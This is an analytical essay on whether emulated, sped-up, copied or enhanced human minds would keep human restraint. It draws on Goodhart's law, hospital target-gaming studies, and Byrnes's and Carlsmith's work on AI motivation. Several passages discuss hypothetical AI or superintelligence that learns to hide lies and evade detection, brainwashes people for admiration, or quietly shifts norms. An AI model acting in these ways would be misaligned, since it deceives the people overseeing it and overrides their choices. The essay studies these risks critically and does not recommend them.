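# Whether faster, copied or enhanced human minds would keep human restraint

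## What restraint is, and how the thought experiments test it

People who take on a goal rarely pursue it to its literal extreme. They ask what the person who set it had in mind, they stop when the result is good enough, and they refuse some means outright. A much more powerful human mind would keep this restraint if it comes from the way human minds work, but the restraint would weaken as the person's power grew if it comes from how little one person can do. Nobody can yet make a human mind much more powerful, so the dispute relies heavily on thought experiments about a person who lives as software and thinks thousands of times faster than before, a person with thousands of duplicates, and a person whose intelligence has risen far above the human range.

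Suppose a ministry orders a hospital manager to cut waiting times and will judge her only by the average time from referral to treatment. She could open extra clinics or move surgeons to the specialties with the longest queues. She could also turn away patients whose conditions take long to treat, which would lower the average but leave sick people without care. She does not do this, and quite possibly never thinks of it.

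She shows interpretive restraint, the habit of pursuing a goal as it was meant, within unstated limits, and not to its literal extreme. Turning the patients away would be over-literal pursuit, which means satisfying a goal's stated wording or measure in a way that defeats its purpose.

Real health services have come close to the manager's bad option. The Institute for Government's *Targets alone will not solve the NHS backlog* warns that waiting-list targets could lead English hospitals to discourage family doctors from referring patients. The BBC's *Does the four-hour A&E target matter?* describes ambulances queuing outside emergency departments so that the four-hour clock does not start. Bevan and Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) describes how many local health bodies met a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours by refusing to book appointments any further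 ahead.

Restraint varies from person to person. Bevan and Hood sort health providers into four types by motive. "Saints" report their own failures. St George's, a London hospital trust, for example, suspended its heart and lung transplant work after a run of bad results, before the government withdrew its status as a transplant centre. "Honest triers" do not advertise their failures, but they do not manipulate the data. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's aims but game the target when they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" do not share those aims and manipulate data to hide what they do. The manager in the example is at least an honest trier, but reactive gamers want roughly what she wants and behave differently, so having her aims does not guarantee restraint.

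### Optimization power and Goodhart's law

Any claim about what happens to restraint as power grows needs some measure of power. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky offered one. Optimization power, as Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, defines it, is how far a mind can push outcomes towards what it ranks highest. To calculate it, rank all the options by the mind's own preferences, count those at least as good as the one it reached, and divide by the total. The answer in bits is:

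optimization power = −log₂ (options at least as good as the one reached ÷ all options)

If the manager finds the best of 1,000 possible plans, the share of plans at least as good as hers is one in a thousand, and she has exerted about 10 bits. A plan in the middle of the ranking scores 1 bit. Each further bit halves the share, so the best plan in a million scores about 20.

The number depends on how one counts or weights the options, as Yudkowsky points out, and for most real problems nobody can calculate it exactly. It also depends on the ranking. Suppose that 50 of the thousand plans, including hers, would lower the waiting figure at least as much as hers. Her choice scores a little over 4 bits if the plans are ranked by that figure alone, but it may be the best of the thousand, and score about 10 bits, if they are ranked by everything she cares about, including patients. An observer who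 looks only at the waiting figure cannot tell whether she rejected the other 49 plans or failed to find them, and most of the disagreement about human restraint comes from that ambiguity.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure does not single out intelligence, since wealth and political power also let people reach unlikely goals. This breadth is useful for the question of restraint because it allows a dictator, a rich man and a very fast thinker to be compared on the same scale.

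Goodhart's law explains why the amount of power should matter. It holds that a measure that tracks a goal in ordinary cases tends to stop tracking it when people try hard to optimize the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated the law in 1975 while writing about British monetary policy. Bevan and Hood connect it with the British government's failed attempt to control inflation in the 1980s by setting targets for the money supply.

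Of the manager's thousand plans, most that lower the waiting figure slightly probably do so by treating people sooner. The few that lower it most are more likely to do so by getting rid of patients. A weak search guided only by the figure would therefore usually find a harmless plan, but a strong search would usually need something besides the figure to guide it to one.

### Emulation, speed-up, copying and enhancement

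Most of the thought experiments start with a brain emulation, a computer program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. By assumption, the emulation keeps the person's cognitive structure, meaning the drives, learning processes and habits of reasoning that human brains share.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. Both match a brain's outputs, but an emulation does so by running the same internal causal process, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It would imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up.

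A program fitted to the manager's past decisions would turn down the bad plan in familiar situations, but we would learn very little from that about what she would do with ten thousand times as long to think. Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence of a faithful copy. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained a neural network to translate between them. The fly walked very realistically, though a worm has no legs and so no wiring for walking.

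Emulated people remain hypothetical. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that nobody had uploaded even a fly as of September 2026. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses was about one cubic millimetre.

There are several ways to make an emulation more powerful, and they correspond roughly to the three forms of superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Speed-up means running the same mind faster, so that it has more thinking time per calendar day. Enough speed-up produces what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence. In a passage that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom imagines an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed that writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, the hospital manager would have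 nearly fourteen months to think during a one-hour meeting.

Copying means running many instances of one mind at once. A thousand copies of a manager could each take a ward, a budget line or a supplier. This corresponds to Bostrom's collective superintelligence, a system of many smaller intellects. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* (2014) summarises his view that such a system is best at work that can be divided into parts and done in parallel. Someone could also ask every copy for a plan and keep only the plan with the best waiting figure, which adds a search to the thinking each copy does.

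Enhancement raises a person's reasoning ability while leaving their drives as they were. Its extreme form is quality superintelligence, which the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom compares the difference to the gap between humans and other animals. Enhancement is the least well specified of these changes, because nobody knows whether a real brain's reasoning ability can be raised without changing its drives.

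The changes may not stay separate for long either. Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. For example, a manager with centuries of thinking time could use some of that time to work out how to make herself more intelligent.

### Where restraint might come from

At least eight things could stop the manager from turning patients away.

| Source of restraint | How it stops the manager | What it relies on |
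|---|---|---|
| Grasp of what was meant | She knows the ministry wants people treated sooner | Understanding other people's intentions |
| Competing desires | She wants patients to recover as well as a good figure | Wanting several things at once |
| Pride and shame | She would hate to be the manager who sent sick people home | Caring how others see her, whether present or imagined |
| Unwillingness to do certain acts | She will not abandon a patient or lie to one | Motives that judge the act itself |
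| Effort and boredom | Screening out slow cases would take months of dull work | The cost of thinking and acting |
| Failure to think of extreme plans | The plan never occurs to her | A short search through few options |
| Fear of being caught | An inspector or a reporter would find out | People who can detect and punish |
| Dependence on others | Doctors and clerks would refuse to go along | Needing other people's work and consent |

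Competing desires and unwillingness to do certain acts can look alike from outside, but a clever argument affects them differently. The manager's wish that her patients recover is a consequentialist desire, meaning a desire for some future state of the world, however it comes about. Suppose someone persuades her that turning away a hundred patients this year would free the money to cure a thousand next year. Her wish for recoveries now counts in favour of the plan. Her unwillingness to abandon a patient is an action-focused motive, which concerns the act itself and not its results, so the promise of a thousand cures does nothing to satisfy it. Restraint that rests on consequentialist desires alone is therefore harder to maintain in a mind that can find more and better arguments of this kind.

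Pride and shame raise a different problem because they seem to need an audience, though an imaginary one may be enough. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed that humans have an innate drive, which he calls Approval Reward, that makes the imagined approval of people they admire rewarding in itself.

The top half of the table roughly corresponds to cognitive structure and the bottom half to limited power. The division is only rough because boredom and fear are also states of the brain, and a faithful emulation would have them. But it might lack the circumstances that trigger them. A manager who can delegate dull work to a copy has less to bore her, and one who can outthink every inspector has less to fear, even though her capacity for boredom and fear hasn't changed.

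Sometimes only one source of restraint holds a person back. Bevan and Hood's example of a rational maniac is Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. He appeared able to stop when he had good reason to think he was under suspicion. Fear of being caught restrained him intermittently, and apparently nothing else did. It is harder to tell what restrains the ordinary manager, because all eight sources may favour the same decent act, and her conduct doesn't show which of them was needed.

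### The logic of the test

The thought experiments try to separate these sources of restraint by raising a person's power and leaving her cognitive structure alone. If the manager still refuses to turn patients away when she thinks 10,000 times faster, then structure is enough to produce restraint, at least up to that level of power. If she gives in, her limited power must have been part of what restrained her before. Structure may still restrain her in some ways, since she might willingly discourage referrals but refuse to falsify a death certificate.

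The kind of power also matters, because each change removes different limits. Speed-up lets her complete long, tedious schemes in little calendar time. Copying gives her a staff who think as she does, so she no longer needs the consent of doctors and clerks who might refuse. Enhancement makes possible plans she would never have thought of before. If her restraint survived speed-up but failed under copying, the first explanation to suspect would be that it had depended on her need for other people.

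New Zealand's emergency departments offer a small real-world version of the test. In 2009 the government set a target that 95% of patients should leave the department within six hours. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, studied four hospitals before and after the target was introduced. For one check, they compared the share of admitted patients whose recorded stay ended in the last 15 minutes before the limit with the shares in the 15-minute periods on either side. In 2009 only one hospital had an excess just inside the limit, and it was small. By 2012 the excess was about four percentage points at three of the hospitals and more than eight at the fourth.

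Tenbensel and colleagues attribute the growth in gaming largely to hospitals adding or enlarging short-stay units next to their emergency departments, where staff could move a patient shortly before the six hours ran out. Some of the good conduct in 2009 therefore seems to have come from having nowhere to move patients. The comparison is limited because bunching near the deadline is indirect evidence of gaming, and moving a patient to an observation bed is much milder than refusing a patient.

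It also has a confound, as do the thought experiments, because more power usually comes with new experience. Gaming in New Zealand grew after the hospitals had made the real improvements the target could bring, so honest ways to improve the figure may have been running out just as the short-stay units opened. Staff had also had three years to learn how the target worked. Bevan and Hood describe how honest providers can start gaming when they find that honesty puts them at a disadvantage, even if they have gained no power.

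For an emulation the same problem is far larger. One calendar year at 10,000 times human speed is ten thousand years of experience. If the manager came out of it willing to empty the waiting list by any means, the cause might be her new power, or that nobody stays the same person for ten thousand years. A thought experiment can add a control, a second copy that lives through the same ten thousand years at ordinary speed. The control is imperfect because the slow copy would have normal human company, while the fast one would experience a colleague's ten-second answer as a wait of more than a day. No such control is possible for enhancement, because greater reasoning ability changes what a person does only through the new thoughts it lets them have.

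## The view that restraint is part of human motivation and would last

On one view, the hospital manager would keep her scruples after being sped up. She refuses to turn patients away because of what she wants and what she would be ashamed to do, and running her brain faster would change neither. Most of the people whose work supports this view started from other questions. Some asked whether copying human minds would be a safer route to powerful intelligence than building artificial minds from scratch. Others tried to explain why people so often behave decently when simple models of a rational agent predict that they would not.

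### Emulated people as a known quantity

Anna Salamon made the case for emulation in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can match people across most intellectual work.) Salamon said that values differ starkly even among animals, and that the range of possible values seems to be much wider. In Salamon's view, most of the large-scale changes a very powerful mind could make to the world would kill us, so the designer of an artificial mind has to give it values from a small part of that range. An emulation would already have human values, because it is a copy of someone who has them.

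The argument depends on the emulated person being familiar, not especially good, because people have long practice in judging one another. The ministry that appointed the manager could look at her record, talk to her former colleagues and give her small responsibilities before large ones. If the emulation runs the same internal processes as her brain, as the strict definition requires, all of that evidence applies to the copy too. The ministry would then have the same reasons to trust the copy, or to worry about it, as it had with her.

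Software would also allow vetting that no employer can do now, because someone could start the same emulation repeatedly from the same saved state and see what the person did in many different situations. Salamon illustrated this with the Panopticon, a prison designed for constant surveillance, and said that moral objections might rule out such vetting. Speed would help too. If the group that first achieved emulation had a four-year lead over its rivals and ran its emulations at a thousand times human speed, the emulations would have four thousand years to work out safety measures for AI.

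Salamon qualified this argument. She said that emulations "maybe" care about keeping us alive, and showed a picture of marching soldiers, who also have human values. She also did not expect a world with emulations to stay the same for long. Emulated researchers could design AGI sooner than we could, and somebody could try out altered versions of an emulated brain and copy whichever worked best. She warned that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". Her argument is therefore a better reason to trust sped-up or copied people than enhanced ones.

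It also has a gap, because nearly everything we know about judging people comes from watching people of ordinary power, who live among others able to stop them. The manager's record shows that she has human values and behaves well in those conditions, but not which part of her values restrains her or whether that part depends on those conditions.

### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Steven Byrnes, who coined the term Approval Reward, has tried to identify which part of human motivation produces restraint. He expects powerful AIs to pursue their goals ruthlessly by default, so he has to explain why humans, who are also intelligent, mostly don't. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, traces human restraint to a peculiarity in how the brain produces reward. He finds it unsatisfying to say that people just aren't smart or reflective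 enough to be ruthless.

Byrnes's model of the brain has two parts. As Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises it, a learning subsystem learns from experience during a person's life, while a mostly hardwired steering subsystem sets the goals and sends the reward signals that shape the learning. Reward here means a signal inside the brain, such as the one that eating cheese triggers in a hungry mouse. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) describes a desire as a learned idea that was active just before a reward and so came to seem good in itself. A desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward.

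That last condition makes it puzzling that anyone keeps following a norm in private, where no praise follows. Byrnes's answer is that the brain can produce reward from thought alone. In his simplest example, the sight of a big spider triggers an innate unpleasant reaction. Knowing that a spider is somewhere nearby is also unpleasant, and stays so. Otherwise people would feel better as soon as they closed their eyes, and would learn to deal with spiders that way. The steering subsystem generalises from seeing the spider to thinking about it, and each such thought brings a real signal, so the aversion does not die out.

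Byrnes proposes that one circuit produces similar signals about other people. Its effect depends on whether a person regards someone as a friend, meaning anyone they like or admire, or as an enemy, and on whether that someone is thinking about them. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to believe that a friend is happy and unpleasant to believe that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward is the special case where the friend is thinking about the person, who feels good if the friend is pleased with them and bad if not. With enemies the effects reverse, and people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick fights with them.

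On this account, sympathy is an unreliable source of the manager's restraint. She can relieve her discomfort at a patient's suffering by treating him, but also by not thinking about him, regarding him as unimportant or persuading herself that he is fine. These are all easier when patients are on a waiting list than when she sees them on a ward. Even when sympathy moves her to act, it gives her a consequentialist desire for people to feel better, by whatever means. Byrnes points out that it gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) suggests that a superintelligence with sympathy and nothing to balance it might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. That would be an over-literal pursuit of kindness, and more power would make it worse.

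Approval Reward counters sympathy by making people care how others would see the means they use. Suppose the manager trained under a matron she admired. When the matron praised her for staying late with a frightened patient, it felt good. The signal then spread, like the aversion to spiders, to times when the matron was elsewhere and the manager only imagined what she would think. Byrnes believes Approval Reward probably triggers signals thousands of times a day in most people, including when they are alone. After some years, the manager sees herself as someone who doesn't abandon patients, and she takes pride in living up to that whether or not anyone is watching.

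Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices it following a rule. The robot would come to want him to notice it following rules, but would have no reason to follow them out of his sight. Approval Reward instead depends on what the person is thinking, including the plans she is considering, so a shabby plan feels bad before she has done anything.

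### Why pride would not lead to manipulation

A powerful person who craves approval could get it by deceiving or brainwashing people, so she might seem more dangerous than one who doesn't. The AI researcher Abram Demski described the equivalent problem in machines. A machine that tries to get the best possible evaluation from a human will manipulate the human, but one that judges its plans by the human's present opinion will not, because the human would hate a plan to brainwash her.

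Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, argues that pride works like Demski's better machine. In his example, Alex takes pride in his honesty and admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval, and he could try to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. If he cared only about Hugh's future opinion, a trick that was sure to work would be as good as being honest. But Alex imagines Hugh while he decides what to do, and the imagined Hugh knows about the trick and is appalled by it now, even if it would later fool the real Hugh.

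This step in the account matters most for the sped-up manager. More power would make it easier to fool the matron, but the matron the manager imagines would think no better of the plan. The observer need not exist. People act on what they suppose Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and no amount of power would let them change a fictional character's opinion by brainwashing. In a comment on the post, Byrnes adds that people sometimes follow such a self-image even when they are confident that those they care about most will despise them for it. He does not claim that pride always outweighs other motives, so Alex may still deceive Hugh.

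The same drive could explain why the manager asks what the ministry meant. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's remark that normal people would say we should try a different way of helping if the creatures we are trying to help really dislike the one we're using. Byrnes attributes that intuition to Approval Reward, which makes people care whether others would approve of what they do.

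This view could also explain why people so rarely begin outlandish plans. An 18-year-old who means to become a doctor in 15 years needs a motive for taking a chemistry class today, and Byrnes thinks that motive is nearly always the approval, real or imagined, that the class itself brings. A manager who planned to improve a hospital's figures by refusing sick patients would feel shame at the first step, while the benefit would be far away. On this account, she can think of the plan without being tempted by it, so her restraint does not depend on being too slow or too dull to think of it.

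All of this is a hypothesis. Byrnes places the circuit in a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures deep in the brain, but nobody has identified it. He concedes that two, three or seven circuits could have produced the behaviour he explains with one. He bases his estimate that something like 99% of people follow and enforce norms for their own sake on his general view of how trusting societies work, not on a survey. A faithful emulation would include whatever produces pride, even if nobody had found it. But nobody can say with much confidence how an unknown mechanism would behave in conditions that no human brain has met.

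The drive also leads people to behave well only if the people they admire do. Staff in New Zealand's emergency departments presumably had ordinary social instincts, but the gaming still grew. A nurse who saw every colleague she respected move patients to the short-stay unit just before the deadline may have felt no shame in doing the same.

### Felt obligation

Psychologists who don't rely on Byrnes's circuit have made a similar distinction between wanting approval and wanting to deserve it. *The sense of should* (Theriault, Young and Barrett, 2021) begins with Adam Smith, who thought nature had given people both a wish for approval and a wish to be "what ought to be approved of". Smith reasoned that the first wish alone would only make a person want to appear fit for society.

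Theriault and colleagues study the obligation people feel to do what others expect when they are not seeking any reward, social or otherwise. People hold back a cough in a quiet hallway, or sit through a lecture when they need the toilet, though usually nobody enforces these customs. They argue that reputation cannot be the whole reason people conform, because non-conformists are often popular. Their paper is a review with a mathematical model, so it gives reasons to distinguish felt obligation from concern for reputation but does not isolate either motive in an experiment.

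Theriault and colleagues explain the feeling in terms of energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and it has to use more when its surroundings are hard to predict. Defying other people's expectations makes their reactions harder to predict, so people learn to feel anxious before they do it. Unlike Byrnes, who proposes an innate drive with its own circuit, they think the feeling is learned and could grow out of general abilities such as memory and inference.

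Other work on norms makes it less likely that people comply only after calculating their chances of getting caught. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes evidence that the mental machinery for learning, keeping and enforcing norms has many features of System 1 thinking, which is quick and automatic. If so, the manager normally refuses before making any such calculation.

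The felt obligation that Theriault and colleagues describe is nonetheless weaker support for lasting restraint than pride is. At 10,000 times human speed, the manager would hardly see anyone react, and her brain would no longer burn glucose. She would still have the anxiety she had learned, but without the conditions that produced it, she might unlearn it. The feeling also pushes people towards whatever others expect, which is sometimes cruelty. Theriault and colleagues use a separate term, moral obligation, for acting on a personal value against other people's expectations, such as by telling a painful truth. That motive seems better suited to a mind with nobody around it, but their model does not cover it.

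### Constraints as filters and concepts as targets

A motive that lasted could still do harm if a more powerful mind pushed it to an extreme. Goodhart's law applies to people's ideas of honesty or kindness as much as to waiting times, since those ideas were only ever good enough for ordinary cases. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, offers a reason to think that refusals are less exposed to this than goals are. It appears in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*

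Carlsmith observes that an honest person usually treats honesty as a filter, checking that an action is honest enough and then choosing on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action available. She also isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number of lies she tells. She might refuse to lie today even if she foresees that refusing will lead her to tell five lies later. Someone aiming to minimise her own lies would tell the one lie to prevent the five.

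Carlsmith compares the difference to that between identifying cats in unfamiliar photographs and making the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers can identify cats reliably even though their concept of a cat is somewhat alien, as their mistakes on pictures altered to fool them show. He suspects that making the most cat-like image requires a much closer match to the human concept, because searching for the image that best fits a concept exposes whatever is wrong with it.

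The manager could use her unwillingness to abandon patients as either a filter or a target. As a filter, it removes some plans from her list and leaves the rest alone. If she made it a target, she would look for the hospital that abandons patients least, which might be one that never discharges anybody and phones its former patients every night. A small flaw in her idea of abandonment could then shape the whole hospital, while the same flaw in a filter would affect a few borderline plans.

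This is why a filter should tolerate more added power. If the manager can search a million plans instead of a thousand, she has more to check, but passing the check easily doesn't make a plan rank higher. Carlsmith makes a related point about two people, Bob and Sally, who agree about honesty in everyday life but disagree about bizarre hypothetical cases. Someone who trusts Sally to be honest in an unusual situation need not expect Bob to lie in it. Carlsmith would worry more about the difference between them if each had the job of optimising the universe.

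Other desires can still work against a filter, and a mind that badly wants some result may find a harmful plan that the filter lets through. Carlsmith also thinks a constraint needs the right weight. If it is too light, a strong enough goal will override it, and if it is too heavy, an agent may become so afraid of breaking the rule that it is little use for anything. His current guess is that filters are sturdier, but he says he is open to arguments against this.

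The essay describes another way for someone to pursue a goal hard without going to extremes. A virtuous person may work tenaciously to save children's lives because acting well requires it, rather than because she seeks that result for its own sake. Similarly, if the manager cuts waiting times because a good manager carries out what the ministry wants, she loses interest in cutting them once further cuts would no longer serve the ministry's purpose, and having more power does not change when that happens.

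Carlsmith argues that AIs with strange motives might still follow instructions safely. He makes no claim about people with greatly increased powers, so applying his argument to them is an inference. The manager has an advantage over an AI because she already has the ordinary human idea of abandoning a patient, whereas an AI might have only something close to it. But Carlsmith also relies on developers to restrict what their AIs can do, and the thought experiments remove most of the restrictions on the manager.

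### Choosing a different observer

If restraint depends on an imagined observer, a person might escape it by imagining someone else. A reader of Byrnes's *6 reasons* post reported doing roughly this. The reader, who had been "pathologically selfless" in their own words, deliberately replaced the abstract person whose approval they sought with a fictional type they chose. Afterwards they felt pride in doing things for selfish benefit, which they had almost never felt before, and the deaths of people they loved barely affected them. They called the result a mess, though not a failure. This is one person's description of their own mind, but it suggests that someone with ordinary human power can make this change without editing their brain.

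Byrnes's account implies that little protects people's current values from change. An agent that simply wanted to cure cancer would want to keep that goal, since otherwise the cure might never come. People are different, he argues, because most of what they want to want comes from what would impress people they admire. If their friends admire people who change, they are happy to change.

The account also contains a partial reply. People welcome some changes in their values and dread others, and they tell growth from brainwashing by the standards they have at the time. If the manager considered replacing the matron with some ruthless financier as her model, she would still be judging the idea by how the matron would react, and the matron would be horrified. That would probably stop a sudden, deliberate switch made for a bad reason. It would do much less to stop a long series of small changes,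 each acceptable to the imagined observer as the previous change had left it.

A further objection, from a commenter on the post about Alex and Hugh, is that nothing seems to correct the imagined observer if what it approves of differs from what is actually good. Ordinary life supplies some correction, because the real matron can say that she never meant anything of the kind, and colleagues can object. A manager who gets an answer from a human only once every few subjective days or weeks would have to do most of the correcting herself.

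### Byrnes's own doubts about greater power

Byrnes does not think Approval Reward would be enough by itself in a much more powerful mind. In the comments on *6 reasons* he says he has "strong concerns" that it won't work in AGI, though he has no proof that it can't. Some of the difficulties he sees would not affect an emulation. Programmers would have to work out how to write the drive into an AI that never had a human body or childhood, whereas an emulated person has had both. But he also says emulations would keep some of the problems, particularly those from extreme differences in power and the invention of new technology.

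His main worry is that Approval Reward gives people both pride and a plain desire for admiration, and that the desire for admiration is consequentialist. A superintelligence that wanted human admiration could get more of it by brainwashing everyone into adoring fans and then altering their brains so that they could adore it more. Pride might restrain the manager, as it restrains Alex, but it would have to compete with her desire for admiration, and her new power would greatly increase how much admiration she could get by acting on that desire.

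Byrnes presents the question as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist suspects that virtue rests on some lingering fear of being caught, and that pride needs occasional real approval and disapproval to keep it in order. The optimist replies by examining Byrnes's own feelings about honesty. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't particularly mind, but disagreeing with people in public hardly bothers him when he is confident that he is right, even if they will think less of him. Fear of disapproval would predict the reverse, so he seems to fear failing to be honest and correct. This is weak evidence, since it is introspection by one man who describes himself as more neurotic than most, but it does show what a motive that doesn't depend on other people's approval would look like. Byrnes ends up believing that some virtuous motives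 would survive extreme differences in power, but only if they formed in a certain way.

Byrnes describes two ways pride can form, using the example of Bob, a proud wine connoisseur. Bob may take up wine because people he admires are impressed by connoisseurs. Or he may love wine first, come to admire others who love it too, and end up proud of being like them. Byrnes considers the second kind of pride more promising for AI. Someone who wants to impress a person who admires honesty can easily learn to seem honest before learning to be honest, and may never need to go further. He traces his own honesty to an innate dislike of being confused and a delight in understanding things, which grew into pride in sharing what is true.

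The manager may have refused because she wanted the matron's good opinion and had learned what earned it. Or she may have cared about nursing people back to health before she met the matron, and admired the matron for doing it well. Only the second explanation gives much reason, on Byrnes's account, to expect her to keep refusing once she can have anyone's good opinion whenever she wants it. The ministry could not have told from her record which explanation was true, because a manager with ordinary power would turn down the same plans in either case.

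## The view that restraint depends on limited power and would fail

On the opposing view, the manager has a good record mostly because other people could catch her, refuse to help her or undo what she did. She may sincerely believe that she would never send a sick patient away, but nothing has ever tested that belief, and it may be wrong.

Carlsmith has a framework for AI motives that helps to show how this could happen. He asks how satisfied an AI is with the best option inside its limits, how much it wants what it could get by breaking them, how averse it is to the means it would have to use, and how much it fears a failed attempt. The same considerations apply to the manager, and a rough inequality combines them. She refuses a bad plan as long as

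S + p × L > G

where G is what the plan would gain her over her best honest option, p is the chance of exposure, L is what exposure would cost her, and S is how much she dislikes the act itself.

Suppose a plan is worth 10 to a person and exposure would mean a loss of 500. If the chance of exposure is 4%, fear of it counts for 20 against the plan (4% of 500), which is enough to stop her even if she has no scruples. If she becomes so capable that the chance falls to one in a million, fear counts for almost nothing and her decision depends on her scruples. She still refuses if they count for 15 against the plan, but goes ahead if they count for 5.

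Greater power could also raise G by letting her obtain larger prizes, or let her find harmful plans for which S is close to zero because none of her scruples covers them.

### Fear of being caught

The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue, part of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, draws on Byrnes's experience of picturing himself getting caught and feeling ashamed when he is tempted to say something dishonest. The pessimist argues that Byrnes pictures this only because getting caught seems at least faintly possible. A superintelligence could devise lies whose discovery was so implausible as to be incoherent, like "a static spinning spherical octagon", and then nothing would hold it back. On this view, the desire for approval reliably produces cooperation only among people of roughly equal power, who can catch and shame one another.

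Speed alone would put the manager partly in that position. If an inspector asked her for a file and waited one minute, she would have nearly a week to prepare it.

Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), which is about artificial superintelligence, suggests how learning could produce the same result. Byrnes argues that strong goal-seeking tends to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". If an agent suffers only for the lies that others detect, it can avoid suffering by hiding its lies as well as by being honest, and hiding them may be easier. Byrnes makes this claim about artificial agents, and says that evolution made humans less ruthless by giving them social instincts. But he also believes that human brains learn and plan by similar methods. If so, the manager's brain has always been under some pressure to replace honesty with concealment, and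 more thinking time would give that pressure longer to act.

The optimist in the dialogue replies that Byrnes's fear of lying doesn't vary with how much other people would mind, and that aversion to risk is very different from niceness. A ruthless agent that feared discovery would wait until it had a good plan. Fear of discovery does seem to restrain some people, as it apparently did Harold Shipman when he stopped killing under suspicion. But if Byrnes is right about his own motives, at least some honest people are restrained by something other than fear of discovery.

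The pessimist also makes the harder-to-answer claim that pride may work without an audience for a while, but in the long run needs real experiences of approval and of getting caught. The pessimist's reason is that people's behavior deteriorates when they lose social contact or hold unchecked power. The optimist doubts that this always happens, citing Lee Kuan Yew's three decades of power in Singapore, and suggests finding the mechanism that makes such experiences necessary and adjusting it. That might be possible in an AI built from scratch, but it would not help with the manager, because it would change her drives, which the thought experiment is supposed to leave unchanged.

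Byrnes thinks the need may be fundamental because of what he calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". A person's gut reactions to right and wrong come from past signals, such as the look on a matron's face. If the reactions keep updating on new signals, Goodhart's law applies, and the person eventually meets situations in which the signals no longer track what they once did. If the reactions stop updating, they go out of date, because the person's understanding of the world keeps changing and the old lessons lose their original meaning.

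After decades in software, the manager might rarely see a patient, and most of the approval she received might come from officials pleased with her figures. If her conscience kept learning, it would learn from those officials. If it had stopped learning, she might still be horrified by the thought of a nurse turning someone away at the door, but feel nothing about a scheduling rule with the same effect. Byrnes finds both outcomes intuitively unacceptable, but he regards the dilemma as a fact of life that humanity would face even if AGI were impossible. If he has to choose, he leans towards continued learning, which is how people live now.

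This is a better argument than the one about the vanishing chance of exposure, since it does not assume that honest people are secretly calculating. It also predicts that the manager would change slowly, and might not notice, as her conscience went without correction from outside. If only fear restrained her, she would change as soon as she knew she was safe.

### Desires for results that outgrow scruples

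Pride could also survive intact and still be overridden by stronger desires. In Byrnes's account, people have pride, which governs how they act, and desires about how the future turns out, which come from sympathy and the wish for admiration. The pessimist expects the desires about the future to prevail eventually, because the pride is more "squishy and slippery". An AI that wanted everyone in a state of bliss, and also wanted to follow society's norms, might never break a norm but might gradually change the norms, without meaning to, until they allowed what it wanted.

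The manager could do this with patients' right to choose their treatment. To shorten the queue, she might first offer everyone a default appointment with whichever surgeon is free. Some years later, patients have to fill in a form to decline it. Later still, most people think declining is selfish, and a rule forbidding it matches what they already believe. She has stayed within the accepted limits at every stage, but patients no longer have a choice.

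The optimist answers that pride need not be short-sighted. The part of a mind that cares about acting well could notice, and object to, a long pattern of behaviour that was shifting other people's judgement. The pessimist points out that human culture drifts in this way with hardly any forethought. The optimist replies that nobody is in charge of human culture, whereas a single powerful planner can look ahead. This reply works quite well for one sped-up manager, provided she thinks to review her own record.

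The pessimist sees a contradiction in the optimist's account of pride. Pride was supposed to be safe because it depends on a person's acts and not on their results, but now it is also supposed to protect the future. The optimist says that people combine the two by thinking of their lives as stories, in which being decent today and being a force for good over time belong to the same self-image. The pessimist says there will still be trade-offs, and that the future part of the story may be too faint to affect what the person does now. The optimist ends by claiming only that the combination might work.

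The optimist also has a neater argument. A mind with arbitrarily strong sympathy would pursue other people's pleasure ruthlessly, while arbitrarily weak sympathy would have no effect, so there should be a range in between where sympathy matters without overriding everything else. Humans seem to be in that range, since normal people would not force others into a machine that fed them pleasant illusions. The pessimist accepts this for the short term but suspects that, given enough time, humanity too will drift towards the pleasure and away from the things that used to produce it. Byrnes concludes that the pessimist was wrong to call the problem unsolvable in principle, but he thinks it could still lead to failure in practice.

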